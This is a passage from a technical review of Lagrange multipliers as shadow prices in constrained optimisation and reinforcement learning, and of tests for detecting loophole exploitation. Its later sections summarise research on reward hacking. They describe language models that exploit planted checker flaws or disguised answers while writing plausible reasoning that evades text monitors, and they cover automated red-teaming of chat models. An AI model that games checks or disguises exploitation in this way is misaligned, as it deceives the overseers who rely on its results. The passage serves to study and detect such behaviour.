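At exactly 40 hours, the freelancer would lose 8 by giving up an hour but gain only 5 by adding one, so every λ from 5 to 8 is a valid multiplier. At a charge of 6 per hour, for example, the jobs at 8 would still be worth taking and the jobs at 5 would not, so 40 hours would remain the best choice. Ho (2000), in *Computing True Shadow Prices in Linear Programming*, calls the smallest valid value the buying price and the largest the selling price. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) similarly finds that in nonsmooth problems, the multiplier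 gives an upper bound on the gain from loosening the constraint.

A tightening test measures the selling price. If the software reports a multiplier of 5, the tester will expect a 5% cut from 40 hours, which is 2 hours, to cause a loss of 10, but will measure a loss of 16. The extra 6 comes from the difference between the reported multiplier and the selling price, not from exploitation.

Testers may encounter kinks fairly often. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the kinks in the curve correspond to deterministic policies, so an evaluator who sets the limit at exactly what an existing deterministic policy uses could easily be testing at a kink.

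#### Several valid multipliers

Suppose the freelancer's contract states the limit twice, as 60 hours and as 3,600 minutes. Lowering either limit reduces the optimal value by 5 per hour, but raising only one has no effect. The shadow price of 5 per hour can be split between the two clauses in any proportion, so a solver may assign all of it to the minutes clause and report zero for the hours clause.

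Ho gives an example where the repetition is much less obvious. The task is to minimise a cost subject to three minimum requirements, and the lowest cost is 254. Raising the first requirement by 0.1 adds 1.8 to the cost, a price of 18 per unit. But LINDO, a commercial solver, gave a price of zero for that requirement and 13.5 for the third. An experimental program gave 18 for the first and practically zero for the third. Both sets of multipliers are valid, but neither shows the full cost of tightening every requirement. A tester relying on LINDO's output would have concluded that tightening the first requirement would not raise the cost.

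One of Ho's remedies is to change the requirement slightly, solve again and measure the difference. This is a tightening test on the re-optimised curve, so here the test checks the multiplier. The problem also arises in practice. *Spot Pricing When Lagrange Multipliers Are Not Unique* describes rare cases in electricity markets where several multipliers are valid, so there is no unique market-clearing price.

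#### All-or-nothing choices

Solvers also report multipliers for problems with yes-or-no decisions. *An exact solution method for binary equilibrium problems with compensation* (2015) describes the usual procedure. The solver finds the best decisions, fixes them, and calculates multipliers for the remaining problem. These multipliers are valid while the decisions stay fixed, but they do not give the marginal value of loosening the limit in the original problem.

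Suppose the freelancer has 10 hours and can take two indivisible jobs, one paying 60 for 6 hours and the other 38 for 3.8 hours. The remaining 0.2 hours go to odd jobs at 2 per hour, for a total of 98.4. With both large jobs fixed, the multiplier is 2, so a 5% cut in hours should reduce pay by 1. But the two jobs no longer fit together in 9.5 hours. The best plan is now the 6-hour job and 3.5 hours of odd jobs, which pays 67. The freelancer loses 32% of the original pay even though the multiplier was low, the work was fully replanned and there was no loophole.

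*A shadow price in integer programming for management decision* proposes a price for integer programs based on averages instead of marginal changes. This price always exists and is unique. Mukherjee and Chatterjee, in *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price*, study limits that can change only in discrete steps, and show that diminishing returns are enough to make the price of a single step equal the average price. A tester can likewise divide the loss by the size of the cut, then report the result along with the size of the cut. In the freelancer's case, the loss is 62.8 per hour over a cut of half an hour.

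#### Competitors who respond

The envelope theorem assumes that only one decision-maker reacts to the new limit. Caputo studied two firms under an industry-wide pollution limit and found that each firm's multiplier measures the value of a looser limit only if the other firm does not respond. The full shadow value is

$$\text{shadow value}=\lambda+\text{effect of the other firm's response}.$$

The second term can outweigh the first. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their combined output, have no production costs, and may each sell at most 30 units. Each sells 30 at a price of 40 and earns 1,200. If only one firm could sell slightly more, it would gain 10 per extra unit, so λ is 10. But if the limit rises for both, each extra unit the rival sells also lowers the price by 1 on all 30 of the firm's own units, so the shadow value is 10 − 30 = −20.

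In this market, tightening the limit makes both firms better off. If the limit falls by 5%, to 28.5 units each, the price rises to 43 and each firm earns 1,225.5. A tester who tightens a limit for several competing policies at once could therefore see scores rise even though every multiplier is positive. The multiplier predicts the result only when the tester changes the limit for one competitor and the others don't change their behaviour.

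### Honest and suspicious explanations

The same movement in λ can come from exploitation or from ordinary changes in the task.

| Pattern in λ | With exploitation | Without exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Each recorded hour hides extra work, as with 80-minute sessions (6.67 instead of 5) | The limit is strict and real compliance is expensive (10 for the honest firm) |
| Low | Credits replace real cuts (3) | A cheap filter makes real cuts (also 3), or the limit has slack (0) |
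| Sudden fall | The firm discovers credits (from 10 to 3) | The firm installs the filter, or the regulator lowers the requirement |
| Sudden jump | The regulator closes the loophole (from 3 to 10) | A cheap genuine method becomes unavailable, or a stricter limit passes a kink (from 5 to 8 for the freelancer) |

A change in λ is more useful when we know what else changed at the time. If the multiplier falls from 10 to 3 just after the firm installs a filter, the filter is an obvious innocent explanation, and an inspector can check it by measuring the emissions. If the multiplier falls with no new equipment and no change in the rule, the cheap cuts must have come from somewhere else. An auditor then has a reason to look for the source, but the fall is not evidence of what the auditor will find.

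A flat multiplier can prompt the same question. The honest firm's λ rises with every extra unit because real cuts get steadily more expensive, while the exploiting firm's stays at 3 because credits have a constant price. But this comparison works only if the tester knows how the cost of real cuts should rise, because a filter with a constant cost per unit also produces a flat multiplier.

### Multipliers learned in training

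So far λ has been the multiplier of an exact optimum. During training, an algorithm adjusts its estimate step by step, typically with a rule such as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(C_k-b)\},$$

where C_k is the measured cost at update k and η sets the size of each adjustment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the policy has missed its requirements. If it starts at zero and the rule never has to stop it from going negative, it equals η times the sum of all past overruns, minus any unused room.

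The learned multiplier is therefore the state of a controller, and it depends on the step size η and on past violations. With η = 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at zero, exceeding the limit by 5 for 100 updates produces a multiplier of 5, and so does exceeding it by 1 for 500 updates. Doubling η would double the multiplier in both cases. The learned multiplier matches the optimal λ only if the multiplier and policy converge, and the final policy is optimal for that multiplier and satisfies the limit.

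The firm's example shows how long this can take. Suppose λ starts at zero, rises by 0.1 for each unit by which the firm falls short of 10 recorded cuts, and falls by 0.1 for each unit of surplus. At each update, the firm chooses its best plan as if it received λ for every recorded cut. An honest firm's multiplier reaches 6.5 after 10 updates and 9.6 after 30. A low λ early in training may therefore mean only that it is still rising.

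Suppose the honest firm's multiplier λ has settled at 10 when the firm discovers the credits and can buy up to 20 of them. It now makes 10 real cuts and buys 20 credits, a surplus of 20, so λ falls to 8. After five updates λ is below 3. With a step size ten times smaller, the same fall would take 43 updates. How fast λ falls in a recorded trace therefore depends on the step size used in training as well as on the loophole.

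The multiplier also does not settle at 3. The firm buys all 20 credits when λ is above 3 and none when it is below 3, so λ keeps moving between about 1.7 and 3.7. The firm's purchases average about 7 credits per update, but a tester who saved the policy at one moment would find the firm either using 20 credits or using none and missing its requirement.

Slow learning can prolong such swings. After about 382,000 training runs in the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, one multiplier passed the level that should have changed the agent's behaviour. The behaviour changed only after about 390,000 runs, because the policy had to relearn what to do, and the multiplier kept growing in the meantime. When they instead trained a policy in advance for every possible multiplier, the behaviour switched immediately and the multiplier overshot less. A spike in λ can therefore come from slow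 learning alone, with no change in the limit or the task.

In *CLAUSE*, users can also replace the budgets with fixed prices when they run the trained agent. Because users choose these prices themselves, the prices don't measure how much a limit reduces performance.

Even if we knew the optimal λ exactly, we could not identify the policy from it. At a price of exactly 3, a credit costs the firm as much as it earns, so buying none, 7 or 20 is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why such ties should be common. For any fixed multipliers, some deterministic policy is optimal, but the best policy under a limit often has to randomise. When it does, the policies it randomises between must tie at the optimal multipliers. In the monitoring task, which is the extreme case, every policy ties.

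The learned multiplier also depends on what the policy has discovered. Lee warns that in nonconvex problems, a multiplier may belong to a local optimum and may not reflect the sensitivity of the global one. Incomplete exploration has a similar effect. If the firm never learns that credits exist, its multiplier settles at 10, even though the slope of the best achievable curve is 3. A multiplier can therefore be high and stable even when there is a loophole the policy has not yet found.

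## Training experiments that vary the cost limit and record the multiplier

A tester who sees a large loss of return after tightening a limit needs to know how large a loss is normal. Experiments that trained simulated robots at several cost limits, in tasks with no known loophole, provide a baseline. When the limit fell by 60%, policies lost between 71% and 92% of their return in three of these tasks and nothing in a fourth. Much of the loss came from the training method rather than the task, so a large loss is weak evidence that a trained policy was exploiting a loophole. The multipliers recorded during training are even harder to interpret, because they depend on the update rule and on how the software scales the reward.

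### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection. In the four navigation tasks (PointCircle, PointGoal, PointButton and PointPush), a small robot moves around a flat surface and incurs costs when it touches certain objects or areas. In the four velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), a walking robot tries to move forward as fast as possible under a speed constraint.

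For each of 8 tasks, the researchers trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10. They also trained policies at two cost limits, setting the multiplier in three ways at each limit: a fixed value taken from the first experiment, a gradient rule, and a PID control rule. Every combination ran with 10 random seeds, for a total of 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the reported returns and costs are averages over the last 5% of training.

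Each fixed multiplier produces a policy with some average cost and return. Plotting these points gives an estimate of the re-optimised curve. Spoor and colleagues highlight three shapes. On PointCircle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it. On PointButton, it is nearly straight. On Hopper, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

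The best achievable curve is concave, so its slope cannot increase as the limit loosens. Hopper's curve breaks this rule.

### Why Hopper's curve bends the wrong way

The task itself cannot explain the bend. Suppose policy 1 is the best at a price of λ₁ per unit of cost, and policy 2 is the best at a higher price λ₂. Policy 1 does at least as well as policy 2 at λ₁, and policy 2 does at least as well as policy 1 at λ₂. If their costs differ, rearranging these two facts gives

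$$\lambda_1\;\le\;\frac{R_1-R_2}{C_1-C_2}\;\le\;\lambda_2.$$

If training at each fixed price finds the exact optimum, the slope between neighbouring points lies between their two prices, and it can only get steeper as the cost falls. This holds even for a network that can represent few policies, because exact optimisation would skip over any dent in the true curve. A dent in the traced curve must therefore come from the training or from how the researchers measured and plotted the results.

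If runs with ten different seeds reach ten different points on a concave curve, their average lies below the curve, and the gap grows with the spread between the runs. Averaging over seeds can therefore make the curve sag where the spread is wide and rise again where runs agree. The spread was wide on Hopper, where the fixed multiplier chosen for a cost limit of 400 gave an average cost of 429 with a standard deviation of 199. Spoor and colleagues also smoothed their curves, and they suspect that smoothing over very different seeds is why the return on Hopper and PointPush rises slightly over small ranges as the multiplier increases.

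Some runs also failed to find good policies. On Ant, the fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while the gradient rule reached 3,387 with a standard deviation of 23. The problem was milder on Hopper, where the fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 gave a return of 1,292 at a cost of 6.3. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* reports a return of 1,609 on the same task at a cost of 0.2, so the steep first part of Hopper's curve is probably due to weak training at low costs.

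A mismatch between training and measurement may also contribute. Training optimised discounted totals, with a discount factor of 0.99, whereas the reported costs run into the hundreds and appear to be undiscounted. Concavity applies to the optimised totals, so a graph of other totals need not be concave.

### How much return a stricter limit costs

The runs at two limits allow a direct calculation of proportional sensitivity. Trained policies often miss their limit, so the table shows the percentage loss of return divided by the percentage fall in the cost they actually incurred. Returns and costs are for the gradient rule. The last column gives the fixed multipliers that Spoor and colleagues chose for the looser and stricter limits.

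| Task | Limit | Return | Average cost | Proportional sensitivity | Fixed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle | 25 → 10 | 41.80 → 42.43 | 19.94 → 9.61 | −0.03 | 0.80 → 1.07 |
| PointGoal | 25 → 10 | 22.83 → 6.62 | 25.52 → 9.06 | 1.10 | 2.31 → 4.67 |
| PointButton | 25 → 10 | 5.59 → 0.47 | 26.73 → 7.78 | 1.29 | 4.33 → 7.95 |
| PointPush | 25 → 10 | 4.38 → 0.59 | 25.35 → 8.88 | 1.33 | 0.73 → 2.24 |
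| Hopper | 400 → 25 | 1,683 → 1,683 | 358 → 25 | 0.00 | 0.07 → 1.11 |
| Walker2d | 400 → 25 | 3,400 → 3,128 | 382 → 23 | 0.09 | 0.53 → 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 → 25 | 2,940 → 2,746 | 315 → 22 | 0.07 | 0.79 → 1.70 |
| Ant | 400 → 25 | 2,727 → 3,387 | 323 → 28 | −0.26 | 0.61 → 1.28 |

On PointGoal the return fell by 71% while the cost fell by 64%, a sensitivity of 1.10. Given the variation between seeds, this is not clearly above 1, but the values for PointButton and PointPush are. A tester who treated any value above 1 as suspicious would flag both of those tasks, although Spoor and colleagues planted no loophole in them and report none. These experiments cut the limit by a large amount, and a 5% cut could give a different ratio. But returns vary so much between seeds that ten runs would often be too few to measure the effect of such a small cut.

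Using the nominal limits instead of the achieved costs can badly distort the sensitivity. When the PID rule set the multiplier on PointGoal, the return fell only from 24.73 to 22.34. Dividing this 9.7% drop by the 60% cut in the limit gives a sensitivity of 0.16, while the same calculation gives 1.18 for the gradient rule. But the PID policies trained for a limit of 10 exceeded it, with an average cost of 27.47. Their cost had fallen by only 11%, so the sensitivity based on achieved costs is 0.88.

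Achieved costs can mislead as well. With fixed multipliers on PointButton, return fell 93% while average cost fell only from 14.11 to 11.39, a sensitivity of 4.8. Spoor and colleagues describe the result at the looser limit as anomalous. They had picked the multiplier from a smoothed curve, and it gave a cost of 14 instead of 25 and a lower return than the curve predicted. The very high sensitivity therefore comes from comparing two badly placed points.

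### The same task with a different training method

A steep measured curve shows what one method learned, which may be far from the best achievable. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces UCP, a method that trains a single policy for a range of cost budgets. The policy receives its remaining budget as an input, so a user can change the budget later without retraining. For comparison, the paper also includes a version of UCP that trains a separate policy for each budget. Both versions penalise only the part of a run's cost that exceeds the budget.

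On PointGoal, cutting the budget from 25 to 0 reduced the adjustable policy's return from 25.4 to 20.6, a loss of 19%. The return of the separately trained policies fell from 23.3 to 1.6, a loss of 93%. The task and budgets were the same, so the difference came from the training. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* attributes it to the policy exploring more when the budget varies during training.

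The adjustable policy also shows how far the gradient-rule policies in the table were from optimal. On PointGoal, with a budget of 0, it earned 20.6 at an average cost of 1.9, whereas the gradient rule earned 6.62 at a cost of 9.06. On PointButton, with a budget of 5, it earned 6.3 at a cost of 3.3, compared with 0.47 at a cost of 7.78. Even on PointCircle, where the curve traced with fixed multipliers is steep at low costs, the adjustable policy earned almost as much at a cost of 0.2 (50.8) as at a cost of 14.6 (51.4). Part of UCP's advantage comes from standard improvements, such as predicting the full distribution of costs instead of only the average, but these tasks still allow much higher returns at low cost than the steep curves suggest.

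Retraining at a stricter limit can even do worse than keeping the old policy, because a retrained policy is usually expected to beat a frozen one only on the assumption that the retraining works. On PointGoal, the separate policy trained for a budget of 25 had a return of 23.3 and an average cost of only 1.9, so by that measure it already met a budget of 5. The policy trained for a budget of 5 had a return of 13.6. A tester who kept the first policy would have recorded no loss of return.

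Minor technical settings had equally large effects. UCP keeps a separate multiplier for each of several evenly spaced budgets between 0 and 30. On the CarGoal1 task, with 31 budgets, the return fell from 33.3 to 30.1 when the budget dropped from 25 to 5. With only 4 budgets, spaced 10 apart, it fell from 28.9 to 0.1. Storing fewer multipliers thus raised the proportional sensitivity from 0.12 to 1.25.

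A second setting controls whether the multiplier can fall. Because UCP measures only the excess over the budget, the violation is never negative, and a standard update rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it. A multiplier that rose early in training would stay high for the rest of the run, even if the penalty were no longer necessary. The method therefore subtracts a tiny tolerance from the violation. Between budgets of 25 and 0, the return on CarGoal1 fell by 59% without the tolerance and by 16% with a tolerance of 0.0001.

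In velocity tasks, policies can use nearly all of a cost budget while gaining almost no return. On HalfCheetah, the adjustable policy had average costs of 0.0, 4.9, 14.9 and 25.3 at budgets of 0, 5, 15 and 25, yet its return rose by less than 1%, from 3,027 to 3,054. When observed, the trained robots tended to use up the budget early by moving at unsafe speeds, then slow down. On Ant, the return was lower at a budget of 25 than at 0, possibly because the change of speed made the robot unstable.

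When a task has several limits, the effect of loosening one can depend on the others, so the price measured for one limit may change when a tester moves another. CarGoal2 has separate cost budgets for hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three at 0, the return was −0.3. Raising the hazard budget alone to 25 added 2.7, and raising the vase-movement budget alone added 6.9. Raising both added 13.6, well above the 9.6 total of the two separate gains.

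### How the gradient and PID rules move the multiplier

The gradient rule, the standard update, raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. λ therefore peaks when the cost falls back to the limit.

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and a multiplier λ of 2 would hold the cost there. At each update, λ changes by 0.01 times the violation (the cost minus 25), and the cost then falls by the amount by which λ exceeds 2, or rises if λ is below 2. Training starts with λ at 2 and a cost of 35. After about 16 updates the cost has fallen to 25, but λ has climbed to about 3. Because λ is still above 2, the policy keeps becoming more cautious even as λ falls. After about 31 updates λ is back at 2 and the cost is about 15. λ then continues down to about 1, the cost climbs again, and the cycle repeats. A value of λ read from this log could therefore be anywhere from about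 1 to 3, although the correct value is 2 throughout.

The PID rule, short for proportional-integral-derivative, comes from control engineering. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed it for multipliers in 2020 to reduce these swings. With ξ for the current violation (cost minus limit), it sets

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\;K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\}.$$

The integral term I, which cannot go below zero, is the running sum of past violations and does the same job as the gradient rule. The proportional term reacts to the current violation and becomes zero when the cost reaches the limit. The derivative term ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell, so it raises λ while the cost is rising.

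In the example, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.1 to an integral term with K_I = 0.01 would raise λ immediately, while the violation is largest. The cost would fall sooner, and only to about 22 instead of 15. But the improvement depends on the settings. Spoor and colleagues set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and left out the derivative term. The proportional term then adds only as much as one update adds to the running sum, so it does little to dampen the swings.

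The low settings may also explain why the PID policies on PointGoal did not respond to the stricter limit. If λ changes once every 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates. Average costs were about 17.5 above the limit at the end of training, and a violation of that size throughout the run would raise λ by 1,750 × 17.5 × 0.0001, or about 3.1. Starting from 1, λ would end near 4.1, still below the fixed value of 4.67 chosen for this limit. A tester could easily mistake this slow rise for a low shadow price. Neither rule was better overall, because the one that gave the best compliant policy varied by task and sometimes between two limits on the same task.

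#### What the recorded number measures

Even a multiplier that has stopped moving may not be in units of return per unit of cost. The software in these experiments rescales the two parts of the training signal so that they have equal strength when λ is 1. Writing ∇R and ∇C for the directions that most increase return and cost, the policy moves in the direction

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla R-\lambda\beta\,\nabla C\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla C\rVert}.$$

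The effective price of a unit of cost is λβ, but the log records only λ. The rescaling is meant to give λ the same meaning in every task, regardless of reward size, and it does this by removing the information that a shadow price needs. If β were exact, the two terms could cancel only at λ = 1, however steep the curve was. In practice β is a smoothed average of noisy estimates, which is probably why training can settle at other values of λ.

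In these data, the recorded multipliers were a poor guide to how steeply return fell as the cost limit tightened. Between the two limits, the gradient-rule policies lost about 0.98 units of return per unit of cost removed on PointGoal and only 0.27 on PointButton, yet the fixed multipliers were nearly twice as high on PointButton. PointCircle and PointPush had similar multipliers at a limit of 25 (0.80 and 0.73), but at the stricter limit return did not fall on PointCircle and fell by 87% on PointPush.

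The comparison works better within one task. In all eight tasks, the fixed multiplier was higher for the stricter limit. The theory predicts this for a shadow price, but it also follows almost automatically from how Spoor and colleagues chose the values. They looked for the multiplier at which the average cost crossed the limit, and a higher multiplier lowers the cost, so a stricter limit needs a higher multiplier. On Hopper, the chosen value rose from 0.07 to 1.11, about sixteenfold, while the return under the gradient rule stayed at 1,683.

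### Prices and thresholds for language models

Language model developers use the same methods, with limits on computation or harmful content. *CLAUSE*, the question-answering agent with separate budgets for edits, steps and tokens, adds a fact to its working set only if the fact's relevance score exceeds the price of the edit. In tests of different budgets, tightening the step limit reduced delay with little or no loss of accuracy, so the curve for this limit was flat even though no exploitation was known.

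However, *CLAUSE* measures delay by counting steps, and every action except stopping counts as one step. An agent that replaced several quick steps with one slow step would lower its measured delay without answering any sooner. Neither the token multiplier nor the step multiplier would show this, so a tester would have to measure the actual time.

Limits on harmful content produce less regular curves. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a threshold. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. One version uses a separate model to estimate the harmfulness of the current answers and adjusts the multiplier accordingly. This version started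 from a model already trained with λ = 2 and ran for only 20 steps. The multiplier rose while the estimated harm was above the threshold and fell once it was below.

They then repeated the training with four thresholds. Higher scores are better in both columns.

| Threshold | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
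| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |

Tightening the threshold from 1.5 to 1.495, a change of 0.3%, lowered helpfulness by 5.7 points, almost as much as the cut from 1.6 to 1.5. Per unit of threshold, the loss was about 59 points between 1.6 and 1.5, 1,142 between 1.5 and 1.495, and 25 in the next interval. An optimal curve cannot steepen and then flatten like this as the limit tightens. Du and colleagues do not report the spread between seeds, and the jump may be variation between short training runs. Proportional sensitivity is meaningless here, because the helpfulness score has no natural zero and most of the values are negative.

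On the same test questions, the model with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, higher on both measures than the models trained for the three stricter thresholds. Their steep losses in helpfulness were therefore not necessary for safer answers. The model that scored harmlessness was different from the one that set the multiplier during training, so the scores do not show directly whether a policy met its threshold.

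The apparent trade-off also depends on the judge. When Du and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare several models, it tended to rate the more harmless ones as more helpful too. They suggest this is because the test questions concern safety, where a good answer is often a cautious one. A stricter limit might therefore not reduce helpfulness as measured this way.

The way a program stores λ can limit what its log shows. Du and colleagues update the logarithm of the multiplier, so λ stays above zero even if the cost limit has slack. They also cap λ at 10, so a logged value of 10 shows only that the program would have raised λ further without the cap.

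### Multipliers where over-optimisation occurs

Constraints can also guard against over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a proxy score after the true outcome has stopped improving. Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) proposed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to automated red teaming, where one language model writes prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers from another.

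Earlier methods trained the attacking model to make the answers as unsafe as possible, as scored by a classifier. Zhao and colleagues instead required the average unsafe score to reach a threshold of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and rewarded the attacker for variety throughout training. A second constraint penalised gibberish.

Variety fell slowly at first as the requirement became stricter. One measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.128 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.123 at 0.7 and 0.110 at 0.9. The second drop was larger, as concavity predicts. Overall, raising the threshold by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.9, reduced this score by 14%, a proportional sensitivity of about 0.18.

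The multiplier on the safety constraint was highest at the strictest threshold. It rose and fell slightly after the cost did, and in one displayed run it stayed at its maximum allowed value for roughly the first 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues welcome these swings because they want a varied collection of prompts rather than a stable policy, and meeting the constraint again gives the attacker an incentive to try new topics.

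To look for over-optimisation, they scored the prompts with a second classifier that the attacker had never trained against. The earlier method, which maximised the unsafe score, succeeded much less often on the new classifier than on the old one. The drop was generally larger when training aimed for a higher success rate. The proxy went wrong in one example from the earlier method, where the chat model politely refused to define a swear word and the classifier still rated the refusal 79% toxic.

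In this setting, a higher threshold would tend to raise the multiplier λ even if every attack were genuine. The risk of over-optimisation also tends to rise with the threshold, so a high λ could appear to predict exploitation. A fair test would compare runs at the same threshold and check whether those with more over-optimisation had different multipliers. Zhao and colleagues do not report that comparison, and they used the second classifier, not λ, to detect the over-optimisation.

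## Experiments in which the loophole was planted

Researchers who plant a loophole in a task can check afterwards which answers depended on it, which gives them the labels that the cost-limit experiments lacked. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, exploiting models kept their score as the limit shrank, while honest models lost theirs. The difference was clear, but it was the opposite of the one a tightening test looks for. Later experiments found honest answers that also survive a tighter limit. A tester therefore can't tell whether a model is exploiting a loophole from whether its score collapses, unless the tester knows how honest work on the same task responds to the tighter limit.

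### Cutting off a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often train them with a reward that depends only on a program's check of the final answer. A model can therefore take its answer from a loophole and write plausible reasoning around it, and a monitor that only reads the text may miss this. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, a test designed for this case. The test is based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task.

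TRACE takes a complete piece of reasoning, keeps only the first part of it, and forces the model to answer at once. In maths, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut and recorded the share that earned the reward. In code, they generated one program per cut and recorded the share of test cases it passed, or a full reward if it used a planted flaw in the checker. Repeating this at rising percentages gives a curve of average reward against q, the fraction of the reasoning kept. The TRACE score is the area under that curve:

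$$\text{TRACE score}=\int_0^1 \bar R(q)\,dq.$$

The reward is the recorded one, with the loophole still in place. The following made-up curves show how the score works:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Exploiter | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

This is a tightening test on a frozen policy, with reasoning as the limited resource. Removing the last quarter of the reasoning halves the honest solver's reward, a proportional sensitivity of 2, but doesn't change the exploiter's reward. A tester who treated any sensitivity above 1 as suspicious would flag the honest solver instead of the exploiter.

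### Four loopholes and their labels

Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in maths problems and two in programming problems. They had a way to tell which responses relied on each loophole.

| Task | Planted loophole | Check for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | Replace it with a wrong answer and see whether the model now fails |
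| Maths | The checker accepts any negative number | Mark the same answer with a correct checker |
| Code | The prompt contains the solution, with an instruction not to use it | Replace it with a wrong solution |
| Code | The checker accepts any program containing the keyword "else" | Mark the same program by its test cases alone |

In one maths question, the number 0 is placed before the text, which asks how many carrots a horse can earn by moving around a chessboard. The exploiting model calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, then concluded that the answer was 0. With the checker that accepted negative numbers, a model calculated 22 and answered −22. In both cases, most of the reasoning looked like an ordinary attempt at the problem.

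For each loophole, the researchers trained a model until it earned more reward than an otherwise identical model trained on the same task without the loophole. They labelled a response as hacking if it earned the reward only with the loophole in place. Replacing the hint with a wrong one is a stricter check than removing it, because a model that could have solved the problem may still follow the wrong hint. The label therefore shows that the response relied on the hint, but not that the model needed it.

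Testers of a real system don't have a non-exploiting model to compare it with, so TRACE uses the model's average score before training as its threshold and counts any response that scores higher as hacking. During training, the exploiting model's score rose sharply while the non-exploiting model's stayed flat. Reasoning length and drift from the starting model changed in much the same way for both models, so neither measure could replace the truncation test.

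Wang, Joshi and colleagues report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged responses that are real exploits) with recall (the share of real exploits that are flagged). In the main maths test, which used the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0. The monitor, a much larger language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating, levelled off near 0.7. In code with hinted solutions, TRACE stayed at about 0.6, while the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only part of the maths training data had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8.

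If half of the responses are exploits, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Compared with that baseline, the maths result is excellent, but an F1 of 0.6 in code could come from a detector that is little use on its own.

The researchers also tried to find a loophole without knowing it in advance. They grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the disguised answers. However, they told the model in the printed prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the experiment doesn't show that TRACE can uncover an unknown loophole.

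### When to expect a collapse

The direction of the effect depends on how much of the limited resource the exploit uses (e) and how much an honest solution uses (h). If the limit falls to b′, a frozen exploiting policy keeps its score when e ≤ b′, and a frozen honest policy does when h ≤ b′. Copying an answer from the prompt needs almost no reasoning, so e is close to zero and the exploit still works after nearly any cut. An honest solution to a hard problem may need most of its reasoning, so h is large and a moderate cut can make it fail.

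If an exploiter's gain depends on where a limit lies, tightening the limit makes the gain collapse, so lowering the inspection threshold slightly exposed all the job-splitter's work to inspection. Programs that pass a numerical check only because the error tolerance is loose should likewise fail when the tolerance is tightened.

An exploit that relies on a flaw in how the limited quantity is measured can instead be resilient to a tighter limit. The contest program that does all its work before the timer starts has a recorded time of almost zero, so it still passes when the limit is cut from ten seconds to five, while a legitimate program that needs eight seconds fails.

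Many loopholes take an intermediate amount of work to exploit. Wang, Joshi and colleagues disguised some answers as small calculations, for example writing 12 as 3×3+3. Models took longer to learn to use hints that needed more steps, but all of them eventually earned nearly the full reward. They also tended to write down the extra steps, which made these exploits easier for the text monitor to catch. Truncation should work less well on these exploits, because the exploiter also loses its score if the cut comes before the calculation.

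The direction also depends on which score the tester records. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures of how early a model settles on its answer. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random exploit above a random honest response, so 0.5 is guessing. When the prompt contained a disguised correct answer, tracking the model's confidence in the correct answer gave an AUROC of 0.947. When the checker instead accepted any number divisible by 5, the same measure gave 0.100, so it usually ranked the two in the wrong order. The exploiting model was settling early on a wrong answer that the checker accepted. A measure of how consistently the model repeated its own answer gave 0.941.

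If a developer trained a model with a multiplier on reasoning tokens, the multiplier should fall towards zero once the model learned to copy its answers, much as the firm's fell when it discovered cheap credits. This is an inference, because none of the planted-loophole experiments recorded such a multiplier.

Since either a collapse or unusual resilience is possible, a tester has to say before the test which one would count as suspicious. A tester who accepts both as warning signs can find one in almost any result.

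### Honest answers that also survive

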